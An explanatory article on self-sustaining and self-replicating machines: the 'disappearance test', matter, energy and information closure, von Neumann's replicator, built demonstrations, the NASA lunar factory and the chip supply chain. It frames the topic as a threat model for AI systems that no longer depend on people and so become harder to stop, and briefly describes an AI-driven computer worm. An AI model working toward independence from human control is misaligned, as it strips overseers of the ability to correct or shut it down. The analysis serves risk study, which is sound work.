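# Self-sustaining technology and the loss of human control

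## What self-sustaining technology means

Self-sustaining technology is a set of machines that maintains and replaces all its own parts with no human work. Such a set would find materials, generate power, make spare parts (including computer chips), repair itself and decide what to do next. No such technology exists. Writers and engineers have discussed the idea since the nineteenth century, mostly as "self-reproducing machines". Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently taken it up too, because AI systems that needed nothing from people would be harder to stop.

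### The disappearance test

One way to judge how far present machinery falls short of sustaining itself is to ask what would still run after a day, a year and a century if every person disappeared tomorrow.

In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a column for the question-and-answer site The Straight Dope, Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours if nobody were running the power grid. National Geographic likewise gives fuel-burning plants a day at most. Coal plants would fail first, because somebody on a bulldozer has to keep pushing coal onto the conveyor and an operator has to respond to an alarm every few hours. Gas turbines can run for days with little attention, but they need pressure in the pipeline, and some of the equipment that maintains it runs on electricity. A nuclear plant holds enough fuel for more than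 a year but would probably still shut down within a week or so. Hydroelectric plants would last longest, since their fuel is the water behind the dam and they have few controls. The grid as a whole would fail well before its sturdiest plants, because each plant that drops out disturbs the rest. The column is informal and its numbers are old, so the order of failure is more reliable than the times.

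Much of a grid's automation is designed to stop machinery safely, on the assumption that people will restart it. Practical Engineering (2022) recounts that during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, the grid's frequency stayed below a critical threshold for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, relays would have begun disconnecting power plants to protect them from damage. If nobody were there to restart the plants after such a shutdown, the electricity supply would end.

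After a year, what still works is mostly equipment that never depended on the grid, such as the solar-powered lights in Randall Munroe and Henry Reich's account of the last artificial light, which Laughing Squid covers in *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out*. The rest decays. In *An Earth Without People*, the author Alan Weisman told Steve Mirsky that New York's subway crews pump out 13 million gallons of water even on a dry day. When the power fails, the pumps stop, much of the city's underground floods within two days, and the steel columns that hold up the streets corrode until the streets start to cave in a couple of decades later. After a century, plenty of objects survive (Weisman mentions stainless-steel pots), but it is hard to name many machines that would still work, because bearings, seals, batteries and circuit boards mostly wear out sooner and nobody would be making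 new ones.

Machinery would need many additions before it could run indefinitely. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) applies the same test to AI systems together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, asking whether they would keep multiplying if every human suddenly died. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports that the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin had earlier proposed a similar criterion for artificial general intelligence. Cotra's list begins with robots that repair the power supply and the buildings, which are needed just to keep the existing computers running. Making more computers takes quartz mines, wafer plants, lithography machines and new power stations. In the long run, the machines would also have to find substitutes for materials and energy sources that ran short, and guard against rare hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

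The test applies to the machinery that exists at the time, so an AI that could run a power station still fails if people run all the power stations and the robots that might replace them do not exist. Cotra considers the focus on existing machinery an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work about as soon as they can. The test is also all-or-nothing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss weaker versions based on how many people a population of AIs would still need and how skilled those people would have to be.

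### Four properties that come apart

A machine is autonomous if it operates without people directing it. It is self-maintaining if it keeps itself in working order by repairing or replacing its parts, and self-replicating if it produces a working copy of itself. It is self-sufficient if it can operate without supplies or labour from people. In most existing machines, these properties do not occur together.

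The power grid has a fair amount of autonomy, since its relays and controllers respond to disturbances faster than any operator could. But it cannot put a fallen line back up, let alone build a second grid.

A computer virus replicates without human help after its release, but it builds nothing physical. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) present a worm that runs AI models on the computers it infects. They call such threats self-sustaining, but the word fits only while people keep building and powering the computers.

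RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, can partly replicate itself but is not at all self-sufficient. It prints many of the parts for another RepRap, and people buy the remaining components and assemble the new machine. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, therefore class it as an assisted replicator. On the project's website, RepRap's developers put the machine's share of the work at 70 per cent and hope to raise it by printing circuitry, though not chips.

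Some bacteria have all four properties. They live on minerals, draw energy from sunlight or chemical reactions, and repair and copy themselves without help. Jones and colleagues point out that almost every other species depends on others, and they ask why anyone designing a replicator for use on Earth should copy a strategy that so few organisms use. They deliberately made RepRap depend on people, much as flowers depend on bees. This is a good argument about a single machine, but it has less force against a population of different machines. Living things depend mainly on one another, so life as a whole would easily pass the disappearance test. Self-sufficiency is best treated as a property of the whole population of machines, since no single robot has to be able to do everything.

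Self-maintenance can also exist without the other properties. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots out of identical battery-powered struts with magnetic ends. One robot dropped a dead strut and picked up a working one, but an operator steered it from a keyboard and the struts came ready-made. Wyder told Columbia Engineering that true autonomy means robots must "physically sustain themselves" as well as think for themselves. That usage combines two properties, and it is clearer to keep "autonomy" for freedom from human direction.

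Over a long enough period, though, self-maintenance and self-replication require much the same equipment. Every part eventually wears out, so a system that has replaced each of its parts once has made everything a copy of itself would contain. The main difference is speed. A complex of factories that took forty years to remake all its parts might sustain itself without ever growing, while one that took a year would have spare capacity to make copies. So even a population of machines that only stays the same size must still solve the hard problems of manufacturing.

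### Matter, energy and information closure

Closure is the engineering term for the degree to which a system can supply itself. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), which came out of a 1980 summer study of a self-replicating factory for the Moon, gave the idea its usual form. In the section *Feasibility*, the study team asked whether a factory's output equals or exceeds everything the factory consists of and consumes, and divided the question into three parts. Matter closure means that the system can handle matter in every way needed to build itself, from raw material to finished assembly. Energy closure means that it can generate enough energy, in the right forms, to power that work. Information closure means that it can command and control every process involved. Iowa State University (2023) explains that a world without people would have no electricity because nobody would supply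 fuel to the power plants or monitor them. In these terms, the plants lack energy and information closure, and over the following years a shortage of spare parts would show that they also lack matter closure.

A factory can have nearly complete closure in making its product without being able to reproduce itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit Ford's River Rouge works near Detroit with nearly complete closure in making cars. The works took in iron ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and turned out finished cars. To reach closure with respect to itself, the Rouge would also have had to make blast furnaces, rolling mills and lathes, along with whatever was needed to make those.

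A vitamin part is a component that a partly self-replicating system cannot make and must get from outside. The name refers to vitamin C, which humans have to eat but most other vertebrates can make. The NASA team measured dependence on outside supplies by the Tukey ratio, which is the mass of those supplies divided by the mass of all the inputs that replication needs. A fully self-replicating system has a ratio of zero. Mass is a poor measure of dependence, because a factory that makes everything except a few grams of microchips has a ratio close to zero but still stops when the chips stop arriving.

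Freitas and Merkle think full closure is possible, and they offer two existence proofs. The factories of the United States can evidently make more factories between them, which is meant to establish closure of matter and energy. Computer viruses copy themselves unaided, which is meant to establish closure of information. The factory argument is strong for tools and materials, but people work in those factories, contributing both labour and judgement. Freitas and Merkle reply that an economy which produces all its own structure counts as self-replicating whether or not humans control it. That definition is legitimate, but it sets aside whether the economy needs people, which is what the disappearance test is for. The virus argument is weaker, because a virus only has to direct the copying of some code inside a computer that does everything else, whereas running a mine and a smelter means directing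 thousands of processes while ore varies and conveyor belts snap. Bacteria seem to be better evidence than either factories or viruses, since a single bacterium has closure of matter, energy and information, though it is very unlike a factory.

Full closure is consistent with thermodynamics. An isolated system exchanges neither matter nor energy with its surroundings. Its entropy never falls, so it runs down, and no machine inside it could repair or copy itself forever. A replicator with full closure is not isolated, because it takes in sunlight and raw material and releases heat and waste. It counts as closed because it gets those inputs itself, without a person supplying them. The NASA team described the flows as "of indigenous origin".

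How much a machine must do for itself depends on what its environment provides. Taylor and Dorin stress in *The Next Evolution* that self-reproduction is always an interaction between a structure and its environment, and that the machine can be simpler where the environment does more of the work. A computer virus has working computers to run on, a robot in a well-stocked storeroom has finished parts, and a lunar factory has only rock and sunlight. To assess any report of a self-replicating machine, we therefore also need to know what the machine replicates from.

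### Fresh ore and closed loops

The word "closure" can also be confused with recycling. Taylor and Dorin, for instance, use "material closure" for a machine's ability to collect all its raw materials from the place where it operates, whether or not it reuses any of them. In a supply chain without people, machines do all the work from mine to finished product, and they can use fresh ore. A closed material loop needs no fresh ore because worn-out products supply all the material for new ones.

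A supply chain without people and a closed material loop can each exist without the other. Robots that mined and smelted ore, built more robots and discarded the broken ones would run a supply chain without people, but without recycling their material. A steelworks that melted only scrap would come close to a closed loop for iron while still needing its full workforce.

Machines need only the supply chain to be independent of people, but to last permanently on a finite planet they need the closed loop, because sunlight keeps arriving and hardly any new matter does. Many arguments about self-sustaining machines confuse independence with permanence. If perfect recycling is impossible, such machines would eventually stop, but that doesn't rule out their starting, or running for a very long time on the deposits within their reach. That long time may be all that matters for human control. Similarly,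 showing that robots can run a mine with nobody on site is weak evidence about whether a machine economy could last.

The lunar factory in the NASA study was ore-fed. Its designers suggested sending replicas to distant areas so that the system would survive when local resources ran down. Cotra's machines would similarly move on to new materials as old ones became scarce. On a single planet, there is a limit to how long this can continue. Some reuse might be necessary long before then, though much less than in a closed loop. Taylor and Dorin cite several writers who warned that self-reproducing machines would have to clear away and recycle dead parts to keep them from clogging their surroundings.

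### From Butler to the AI debate

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machine reproduction in the 1860s and 1870s. In *Erewhon* he answered the objection that machines need people to reproduce by pointing out that red clover needs the bumblebee to do so. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann gave the subject its first rigorous treatment. He described a universal constructor, an idealised machine that can build any machine, including itself, from a description and a stock of parts. The 1980 NASA study added mines, furnaces and a power supply, and the engineer K. Eric Drexler later applied the idea at the molecular scale. These earlier designs largely had to take the controller for granted, but the AI debate of 2025 and 2026 has added a plausible candidate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a material economy that could extract materials, assemble robots,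 build factories and power plants, and produce the chips for training the AI that controls the robots. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to industry in space, and treats dependence on human-controlled resources as something that can decline in stages as closure increases.

A self-sustaining system needs a way to copy itself and machines that can make every part, including computer chips. Those machines need recycled or freshly mined materials, and energy, which also affects how fast the system can reproduce. The system also needs something to do repairs and other physical work, and something to direct the whole process. Engineered cells and molecular machines might meet several of these needs in much smaller systems. Once any such system multiplies, copying errors and natural selection may change what it does. People then face the practical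 questions of how they could lose control of it and whether they could keep it dependent on them.

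## How a machine can copy itself

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) designed, on paper, a machine that can copy itself. His design resolved a conflict between an argument that seems to rule out such machines and the evidence from living things. According to the argument, a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it and the means of carrying that description out, so its products should always be simpler than it is, as the products of a machine tool are. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations more complicated ones.

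### Von Neumann's scheme

The machine floats in a container among an unlimited supply of loose parts, which it catches, identifies and joins. There are about a dozen kinds of part. The fullest list, from talks that von Neumann gave to friends in 1948, has eight: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, a part that welds and a part that cuts. He admitted that choosing the parts was a matter of common sense. If the parts can do as much as whole organisms, there is nothing left to explain, and if they are single atoms, the problem becomes one of physics and chemistry.

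Such a machine might copy itself by examining itself piece by piece. Von Neumann thought this possible but awkward, because the parts connect in every direction and it is hard to keep track of which ones the machine has already listed. He preferred to give the machine a description of itself, encoded as a chain of girders in which a side branch stands for 1 and a missing branch for 0. To copy the chain, the machine only has to move along it from one end to the other.

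The design has three components. The constructor, A, takes the description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X out of loose parts. The copier, B, duplicates any description without carrying it out. The controller, C, switches A and B on and off, ties finished things together and cuts them loose. None of these can reproduce on its own. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C, and the combination then reproduces as follows:

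1. The process starts with A + B + C and one description, φ(A + B + C).
2. C switches on B, which replaces the description with two copies of it.
3. C switches on A, which follows one copy, using it up, and builds a new A + B + C.
4. C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases the pair.

The offspring now has everything it needs, but the parent has no description left and cannot reproduce again. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, pointed out that if B makes three copies instead of two, parent and offspring end up with one each. The number of machines able to reproduce can then double every round instead of staying at one.

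The parent uses the description twice because its offspring also need a description if they are going to reproduce. If the parent built that description by following instructions, as it builds everything else, φ would have to include a description of φ, which would have to include a description of that, and so on without end. In von Neumann's scheme, φ describes only the machinery, A + B + C. B makes the offspring's φ by duplicating the chain of branches and gaps without interpreting it. Freitas and Merkle call this double use of the chain, as instructions for A and as text for B to copy, the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference. The argument is not circular, because von Neumann defines A, B and C for an arbitrary X before he substitutes A + B + C for X.

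If the description also covers another machine, D, the parent builds D along with its offspring, so a self-copying factory could also make goods. Changes to the description pass to later generations, which makes evolution possible.

Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts before it could build others as complicated as itself, though he said he had no good estimate. He then moved to a version that is easier to treat mathematically, a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. *From Idea to Reality*, by Taylor and Dorin, reports that the machine and its description take up about 200,000 squares, far more than the computers of the 1950s could handle. Von Neumann never finished this design. In 1995, Pesavento presented a working version, with some simplifications, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

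### The same scheme in living cells

Cells reproduce in much the same way, although biologists worked out the details only after von Neumann gave his lectures. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) matches the constructor A to the ribosomes, which build proteins; the copier B to the enzyme RNA polymerase; and the description to RNA or DNA. For reproduction, DNA polymerase is a closer match for B, because it makes the DNA copy that a daughter cell inherits, whereas RNA polymerase makes working copies of genes for the ribosomes to use. Many molecules share C's job of control.

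The bacterium *E. coli* uses its DNA in both ways. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) describes this DNA as a loop of about 4.5 million base pairs with some 4,000 genes. The cell translates genes into proteins, including the proteins of new ribosomes, and before it divides, it copies the whole loop, whatever the genes encode.

A cell differs from von Neumann's machine mostly in ways that make the cell's task easier. Von Neumann's description lists the steps of construction one after another. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that genes specify chains of amino acids, which then fold into three-dimensional proteins. The folding happens through physics, so the genes don't have to describe it. A ribosome makes only proteins, so a cell is not a universal constructor in von Neumann's sense. It doesn't need to be, since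 Christopher Langton later showed, as Pesavento notes, that a system can reproduce without being able to build everything else.

### What the proof leaves open

Von Neumann showed that a machine can copy itself without logical contradiction, but he assumed that finished parts are always within reach. He also left out fuel, though he considered adding a battery to the list of parts later. Taylor and Dorin add that the machine cannot maintain itself and would be very vulnerable to damage. The copying must also be accurate, because a random change to the constructor, the instruction copier or the controller will usually stop reproduction.

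Von Neumann said that by taking the parts as given, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He showed how a machine could hold and pass on the information for its own assembly, but he barely addressed how it would get the matter and energy it needed.

Lano has since worked out what some of the machinery might look like. The parts are cubes of five types: plain ones, temporary ones that dissolve, and ones that push, glue or sort. The description is a tape of notched shapes, each standing for one type of cube. To read the tape, a pusher pushes small carriers, and a carrier moves on only if its shape fits the code at that point. The carriers therefore deliver their cubes in the right order, and another machine glues the cubes together. Six kinds of small machine do all the sorting, copying and building.

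Lano simulated the machines in a world with a practically unlimited supply of cubes, no gravity, no viscosity, no rotation and joints that never break. The design needs unbreakable joints because a carrier of the wrong shape stays put only if the pusher cannot break the frame around it. With real materials, whether the frame held would depend on strength, wear and how precisely the cubes fit. The design is more concrete than von Neumann's, but it assumes just as much about where the parts come from.

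### Machines that people have built

Freitas and Merkle describe a deliberately absurd replicator from the 1980 NASA study. Robots that are complete except for a fuse arrive on one conveyor belt, and fuses arrive on another. A working robot inserts a fuse into an incomplete one, which makes a second working robot. Freitas and Merkle insist that this is replication. They use the term "Fallacy of the Substrate" for defining replication without reference to the inputs, for instance by counting only copies made from disordered raw material. They are right that there is no natural dividing line.

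According to Taylor and Dorin's *More Recent Developments*, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse used the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a replicator's surroundings must provide, from raw materials and energy to tools and information. He held that a replicator's autonomy depends on how complex a frame it needs. Zuse began building an assembly machine as a first step towards a replicator, but abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked.

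Lionel Penrose's self-copying blocks of the 1950s depended on their surroundings for almost everything. In Freitas and Merkle's account, blocks of two shapes, cut from plywood or vulcanite, sit on a track where they can slide but not pass each other. Shaking the track never joins single blocks on their own, but if somebody first adds a hooked-together pair, its collisions with loose blocks produce more pairs of the same kind. People make the blocks, supply the first pair and do the shaking, and the copying stops when the loose blocks run out. A pair needs no separate description because it is simple enough to act as its own template. It passes on only the order of its two blocks, which is one bit of information. The blocks also show how much von Neumann's guess of millions of parts depended on which parts he allowed.

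Later groups replaced the blocks with programmable modules. Taylor and Dorin trace this line of work from Penrose to the robots of Suthakorn and colleagues (2003) and Zykov and colleagues (2005). Most of it aims at exact copies. In *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, Chirikjian (2022) acknowledges that robots of this type receive modules with motors, microprocessors and sensors. A factory and a skilled worker put these modules together before the robot does "a simple pick and place operation". Taylor and Dorin expect no significant evolution from these systems without much more research, because copying is very slow and needs very specialized surroundings.

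RepRap is a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts from raw plastic, and people buy the remaining components. Each copy can make further copies, for as many generations as people like, provided somebody assembles each one.

Xenobots are clumps of frog cells less than a millimetre across. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that xenobots were unable to replicate. Later that year, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, reported that the clumps can gather loose cells and compress them into new clumps. In the best result, described in the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots*, an AI program designed a parent shaped like Pac-Man, Blackiston built the parents, and they had four generations of descendants, more than other designs had achieved. Somebody still had to provide the loose stem cells.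 The offspring are also balls, so they do not inherit the shape that made their parents productive. By von Neumann's standard, the parts are much too large, because each one is a living cell that already contains the machinery of reproduction.

Wyder and colleagues had one of their strut robots help build another. Six struts can form a tetrahedron, and a seventh, used like a walking stick, makes it faster. A seven-strut robot stood on a slotted platform while a triangle and a three-pointed star, each made of three struts, crawled underneath. The robot reached down through the slot and lifted the corner where the two shapes met. The free ends of the star then moved across to the other corners of the triangle, and the finished tetrahedron crawled away.

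The team adjusted the set-up over 61 trials, and three of the ten attempts after the final change produced a tetrahedron. This was only one generation, and the copy was incomplete because the new robot lacked the seventh strut. In a separate experiment, a tetrahedron picked up a seventh strut from the ground, so making a complete copy looks feasible. But a person steered the struts throughout, the materials for each strut cost more than $200, and the team used the platform because earlier arrangements had failed.

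### Measuring the difficulty

Chirikjian offers two ways to compare such machines. The simpler one is the degree of self-replication:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system ÷ complexity of its parts

When a machine's parts differ widely, Chirikjian divides the machine's complexity by that of its most complicated part. Complexity might mean the number of pieces, the energy needed to make something, or the length of the computer program that directs its manufacture. The fuse-inserting robot scores almost exactly 1 because its main input is nearly as complicated as the finished robot. Chirikjian estimates that the artificial replicators built so far score in the tens or hundreds, and that a bacterium scores perhaps in the millions if amino acids and other small molecules count as its parts. RepRap's score stays low because its inputs include a microprocessor.

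The ratio means little unless we also know how complicated the parts are in absolute terms. A xenobot clump of a thousand similar cells would get a high score, around a thousand, but each cell is vastly more complicated than a Penrose block.

Chirikjian's other measure is entropy, which here means the disorder of the parts before and after assembly. The more disordered the parts are at the start, the more the replicator has to do. If a part can lie anywhere within certain limits with equal probability, its entropy is the logarithm of the volume of positions and orientations open to it. The difficulty of placing it is the drop in entropy:

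ΔS = log (volume of possible starting placements ÷ volume of acceptable final placements)

A flat part may start with its centre anywhere in a square metre and at any angle, and have to end up within a particular one-millimetre square and a particular one-degree range of angles. There are a million such squares and 360 such ranges, so a random placement is right on average once in 360 million tries. The base-2 logarithm of 360 million is about 28, so placing the part correctly takes about 28 bits of information. If the positions and angles of different parts are independent, the bits add up, so a hundred such parts would take about 2,800 bits.

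The task is easier when the replicator has fewer alternatives to distinguish. A square part looks the same in four orientations, which saves two bits of information, and a cube fits in 24 ways, which saves between four and five. A bowl or cage that confines the parts lowers the starting entropy, and a sensor reduces the uncertainty about where they are. A person who lays the parts out on a tray has already done much of the replicator's work.

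This gives a rough ranking of the demonstrations. Robots that collect modules from known positions rank lowest, because someone has already arranged the modules for them. RepRap ranks equally low on assembly, because a person does all of it, but it is the only machine here that shapes raw material into parts. Penrose's blocks start at random positions, but they can move only back and forth along a track.

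The struts face more disorder because they can move over a wide surface and have to meet end to end. A simulation in which Wyder and colleagues let the struts move at random shows how much of this disorder the operator dealt with. The triangle and the star appeared together in only 9.2 per cent of 2,000 runs, each lasting 20 simulated minutes, and a tetrahedron never formed. The team concluded that struts could "grow" even if they acted randomly, but the results show only that the chance is not zero.

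Xenobots probably rank highest, because they gather scattered cells without anyone steering them. But it hardly matters which cell ends up where in a ball, so many final arrangements are acceptable and entropy drops less than the scattered start suggests. A bacterium ranks far above all of these, since it builds precise structures out of molecules that drift at random. A factory that started from ore would face a different kind of disorder, because it would have to separate mixed elements before it had any parts to place.

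Chirikjian points out that a system generally has to be more complex to assemble very simple parts or use raw materials, and that a more complex system has more to reproduce. For example, a microprocessor may help a robot find and sort scattered parts, but the robot's copy then needs a microprocessor too. For space missions, Chirikjian suggests that the machines make heavy structural parts on site, while people send the computers, lasers and other light vitamin parts from Earth.

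## Making every part, computer chips included

A machine economy depends on people as long as they have to supply its computers. To become independent, it would have to make its own computers, along with every bearing, valve and cable in the machines that make them. Engineers have studied this problem mostly for the Moon, where importing each kilogram is so expensive that making as much as possible there saves money.

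### Closure engineering

The NASA team's design for a lunar factory appeared in Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). The team also needed a way to check that a factory could make all of itself, and called this closure engineering. Freitas and Merkle describe it as asking whether the factory can make every kind of part it contains (qualitative closure), whether it can make enough of each (quantitative closure), and whether it can make them fast enough (throughput closure).

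A factory can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might be able to make tungsten filaments but have only enough tungsten for half of those it needs. Or it might make 2,000 ball bearings a year when a copy of the factory needs 10,000, so each copy would take at least five years. If the factory also wears out 2,000 bearings a year, it never has any to spare for a copy.

The engineers start the design procedure by listing every machine and every input, then compare the list with what the factory can produce. They add a machine to fill each gap, but the factory may be unable to make some of that machine's parts, so they repeat the comparison. Once nothing is missing, they repeat the process to remove capacity that the factory doesn't need. Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly states how many of each letter it contains. Correcting one number changes the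 letters in the sentence, which may make another number wrong. Such sentences exist in several languages, and their writers found them with computer programs that make repeated corrections.

The procedure might never end. In a paper on the lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the condition for it to stop. Suppose that making each part on the list requires, on average, m new parts that are not yet on it. If m is 1 or more, the list grows forever. If m is less than 1, the additions get smaller each time round and the list settles at a finite length:

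final number of parts = starting number ÷ (1 − m)

A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part therefore ends with 2,000 if m is 0.5, with 10,000 if m is 0.9 and with 100,000 if m is 0.99. A factory could meet the condition and still be far too big to build. The value of m should fall as the list grows, since a lathe that makes shafts for one machine can make them for most others. But Freitas and Zachary did not measure m, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

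### The lunar factory

The team's factory would start from a 100-ton "seed" and take a year to make another 100 tons of its own components. Robots would strip-mine lunar soil from a ring-shaped pit. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful substances, a fabrication plant would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and assembly robots would put the parts together, all under a canopy of solar cells.

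The team chose trial values for the seed mass and the replication time, then checked them for consistency. Freitas and Zachary explain that the 100-ton seed mass was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. It also lay between an earlier estimate of 433 tons for an interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that could only partly copy themselves. Some equipment could not be made much smaller. A plant that uses acid to leach metals from the soil has to weigh about a tonne, and the two in the design were only slightly heavier. The design was rough, with estimates of the seed's power needs running from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

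The team's analysis of chemical elements was more careful. It used an extraction ratio, which is the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of factory:

extraction ratio = element's share of the factory ÷ (element's share of the soil × extraction efficiency)

The team assumed an efficiency of 93 per cent. Iron makes up about 13 per cent of the soil on the lunar plains, so a factory that was half iron would need about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Copper makes up about 14 parts per million, so if just 1 per cent of the factory were copper, it would need about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The same soil can supply all the elements, so the element that is scarcest relative to the amount needed determines how much soil the whole factory requires.

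Freitas and Zachary calculated this ratio for three lists of elements. The first reflected everything American industry consumed in the 1970s. The second, which engineers call "demandite", was the average mix of non-fuel minerals Americans used in 1968. The third was their own estimate for a factory deliberately designed to be simple.

| List | Elements | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
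|---|---|---|---|
| American industry | 84 | 2,984 | about 300,000 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 | about 163,000 tons |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 | 4,500 tons |

With any of these lists, the factory gets more than 90 per cent of its material from the first 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Most of the digging is for the last tenth. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest, and that a fully independent factory needs a design that closely matches the local soil.

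*LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, explains how the team reduced the number of elements to 18. A factory that extracted all 84 would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, so the team began with the few materials the factory could not do without. They added the chemicals needed to produce those materials, then checked what each added chemical required in turn. For example, hydrofluoric acid separates the metals in the soil, but the process also uses sodium, which comes from sodium hydroxide. Preparing boron for the electronics requires sulphuric acid and calcium chloride.

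The team could not use some of the usual methods because they rely on rare elements. Makers of sulphuric acid normally use a platinum or vanadium catalyst, which the team replaced with iron oxide or powdered ceramic. For nitric acid, it considered an eighteenth-century method in which electric sparks combine nitrogen and oxygen, with a yield of 2.5 per cent at best. The final list contained 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 additional chemicals.

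The appendix makes it plausible that a simple factory could produce all the chemicals it needs, but it is less convincing about computers. The team had not thoroughly investigated how to purify silicon for electronics, and it could not specify how to extract boron because nobody had properly identified a lunar source. A list of elements also doesn't cover how to shape parts, which is most of the difficulty in making a chip. Freitas and Zachary describe the factory's casting and laser equipment but refer readers to a separate paper for the electronics.

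### What existing industry proves

Ford's River Rouge works shows how much industry it takes to make every part of even a fairly simple product, in this case cars without semiconductors. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1,100-acre site, begun in 1918, with a hundred miles of internal railway. It made its own iron, steel, glass, tyres and engines.

Freitas and Merkle offer an existence proof for whole economies, taken from Friedman, in which American factories together make more factories. Its weakness is that people work in those factories. Freitas and Merkle also answer a narrower objection, that such an economy would soon end if its people stopped having children. They reply that if medicine eliminated ageing, an economy of people who never reproduced could last indefinitely. This shows that manufacturing does not need human reproduction, but the ageless people in the example still work in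 the factories.

Friedman's argument does show that existing machines and people can together make every part in any factory, so a machine economy lacks only what the people contribute. The argument also sets an upper limit on how large a self-sustaining system needs to be, since the whole industrial economy is certainly large enough. Today that has to mean the world's industry, because American companies depend on advanced chips from Taiwan.

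### The last few per cent

Several early studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. At 96 per cent, people would have to launch only a twenty-fifth of the material. According to Freitas and Merkle, the remaining 4 to 10 per cent consisted of vitamin parts, which in a self-replicating factory might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. All three are light and hard to make. The factories in these studies made particular products, such as solar cells, and did not copy themselves. Reaching 96 per cent would probably be much harder for a factory that also had to make its own machinery.

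Later designs differ in how they handle vitamin parts. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that prints the mechanical parts for copies of itself from metal clay. It carries several sets of electronics from Earth for these copies, so replication stops when the sets run out. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting with partial closure on the Moon and working towards full closure, with about 12 tonnes of equipment landed over roughly 20 years. It gives progress in robotics and 3D printing as the main reason for optimism about this schedule.

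Friedman points out that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, which is why microelectronics comes first on everyone's list of vitamin parts. Freitas and Merkle calculate that if a chip-making machine weighs several tons and its product several ounces, the machine is about 35,000 times as heavy as the product. At one chip a minute, it takes 35,000 minutes, or about 24 days, to produce its own mass in chips.

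This does not mean the machine could copy itself in 24 days, because it consists mostly of metal, glass and ceramics, which the rest of the factory has to supply. The calculation also assumes that each chip weighs several ounces, but a bare chip one centimetre square weighs about a fifth of a gram. At one chip a minute, even a one-tonne machine would need about ten years to make its own mass in bare chips.

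The mass ratio is more useful for measuring how much chips burden a small factory. To make a few ounces of chips, a 100-ton seed has to include tons of extra machinery and build it again for every copy, whereas a large economy can use the same machinery to make billions of chips.

### From quartz to a finished chip

Making chips takes many different machines. Furnaces first heat quartz with carbon to produce silicon that is about 99 per cent pure. Chemical plants turn this into a volatile compound, distil it and recover silicon with less than about one impurity per billion atoms. Other plants melt the silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, pull out large single crystals and saw them into wafers.

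The wafers then go to a fabrication plant, or fab, where machines build circuits on them in layers. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and further machines etch the pattern into the film or implant other atoms. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of steps over several months.

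The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which lithography machines make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. Each machine has about 100,000 parts from a large network of specialised suppliers, and the Dutch company ASML has long been the only seller. Finally, packaging plants cut up the wafers, test the chips and add the electrical connections that link them to other hardware. For AI chips, this usually includes mounting stacks of memory beside the processor.

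The closure procedure would have to repeat many times for such a chain. The fab needs ultrapure water, special gases, vacuum pumps, patterned masks and light-sensitive chemicals, each with its own supply chain. Nearly all the machines involved contain chips, so making chips requires chips. This is not a problem for an economy that already has plenty of them, but if it lost its last fab, it would have to build another with whatever chips it still had.

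Advanced production is also very concentrated. In a discussion with Lee, Cotra calls the Taiwanese company TSMC the bottleneck in making AI chips, since even companies that design their own, such as Google, rely on it to manufacture them. Machines would therefore have fewer sites to take over, but they would have little to fall back on if one failed.

In a modern fab, automatic vehicles already carry wafers between machines, and Lee assumes that most of the routine work needs no people. The staff are there largely because machines break down. Cotra wants someone to find out how physically automated TSMC is and to map the whole supply chain in the same way, including the power stations. Without such a map, she can only guess how many people keep today's AI systems running, and her guess is tens of millions.

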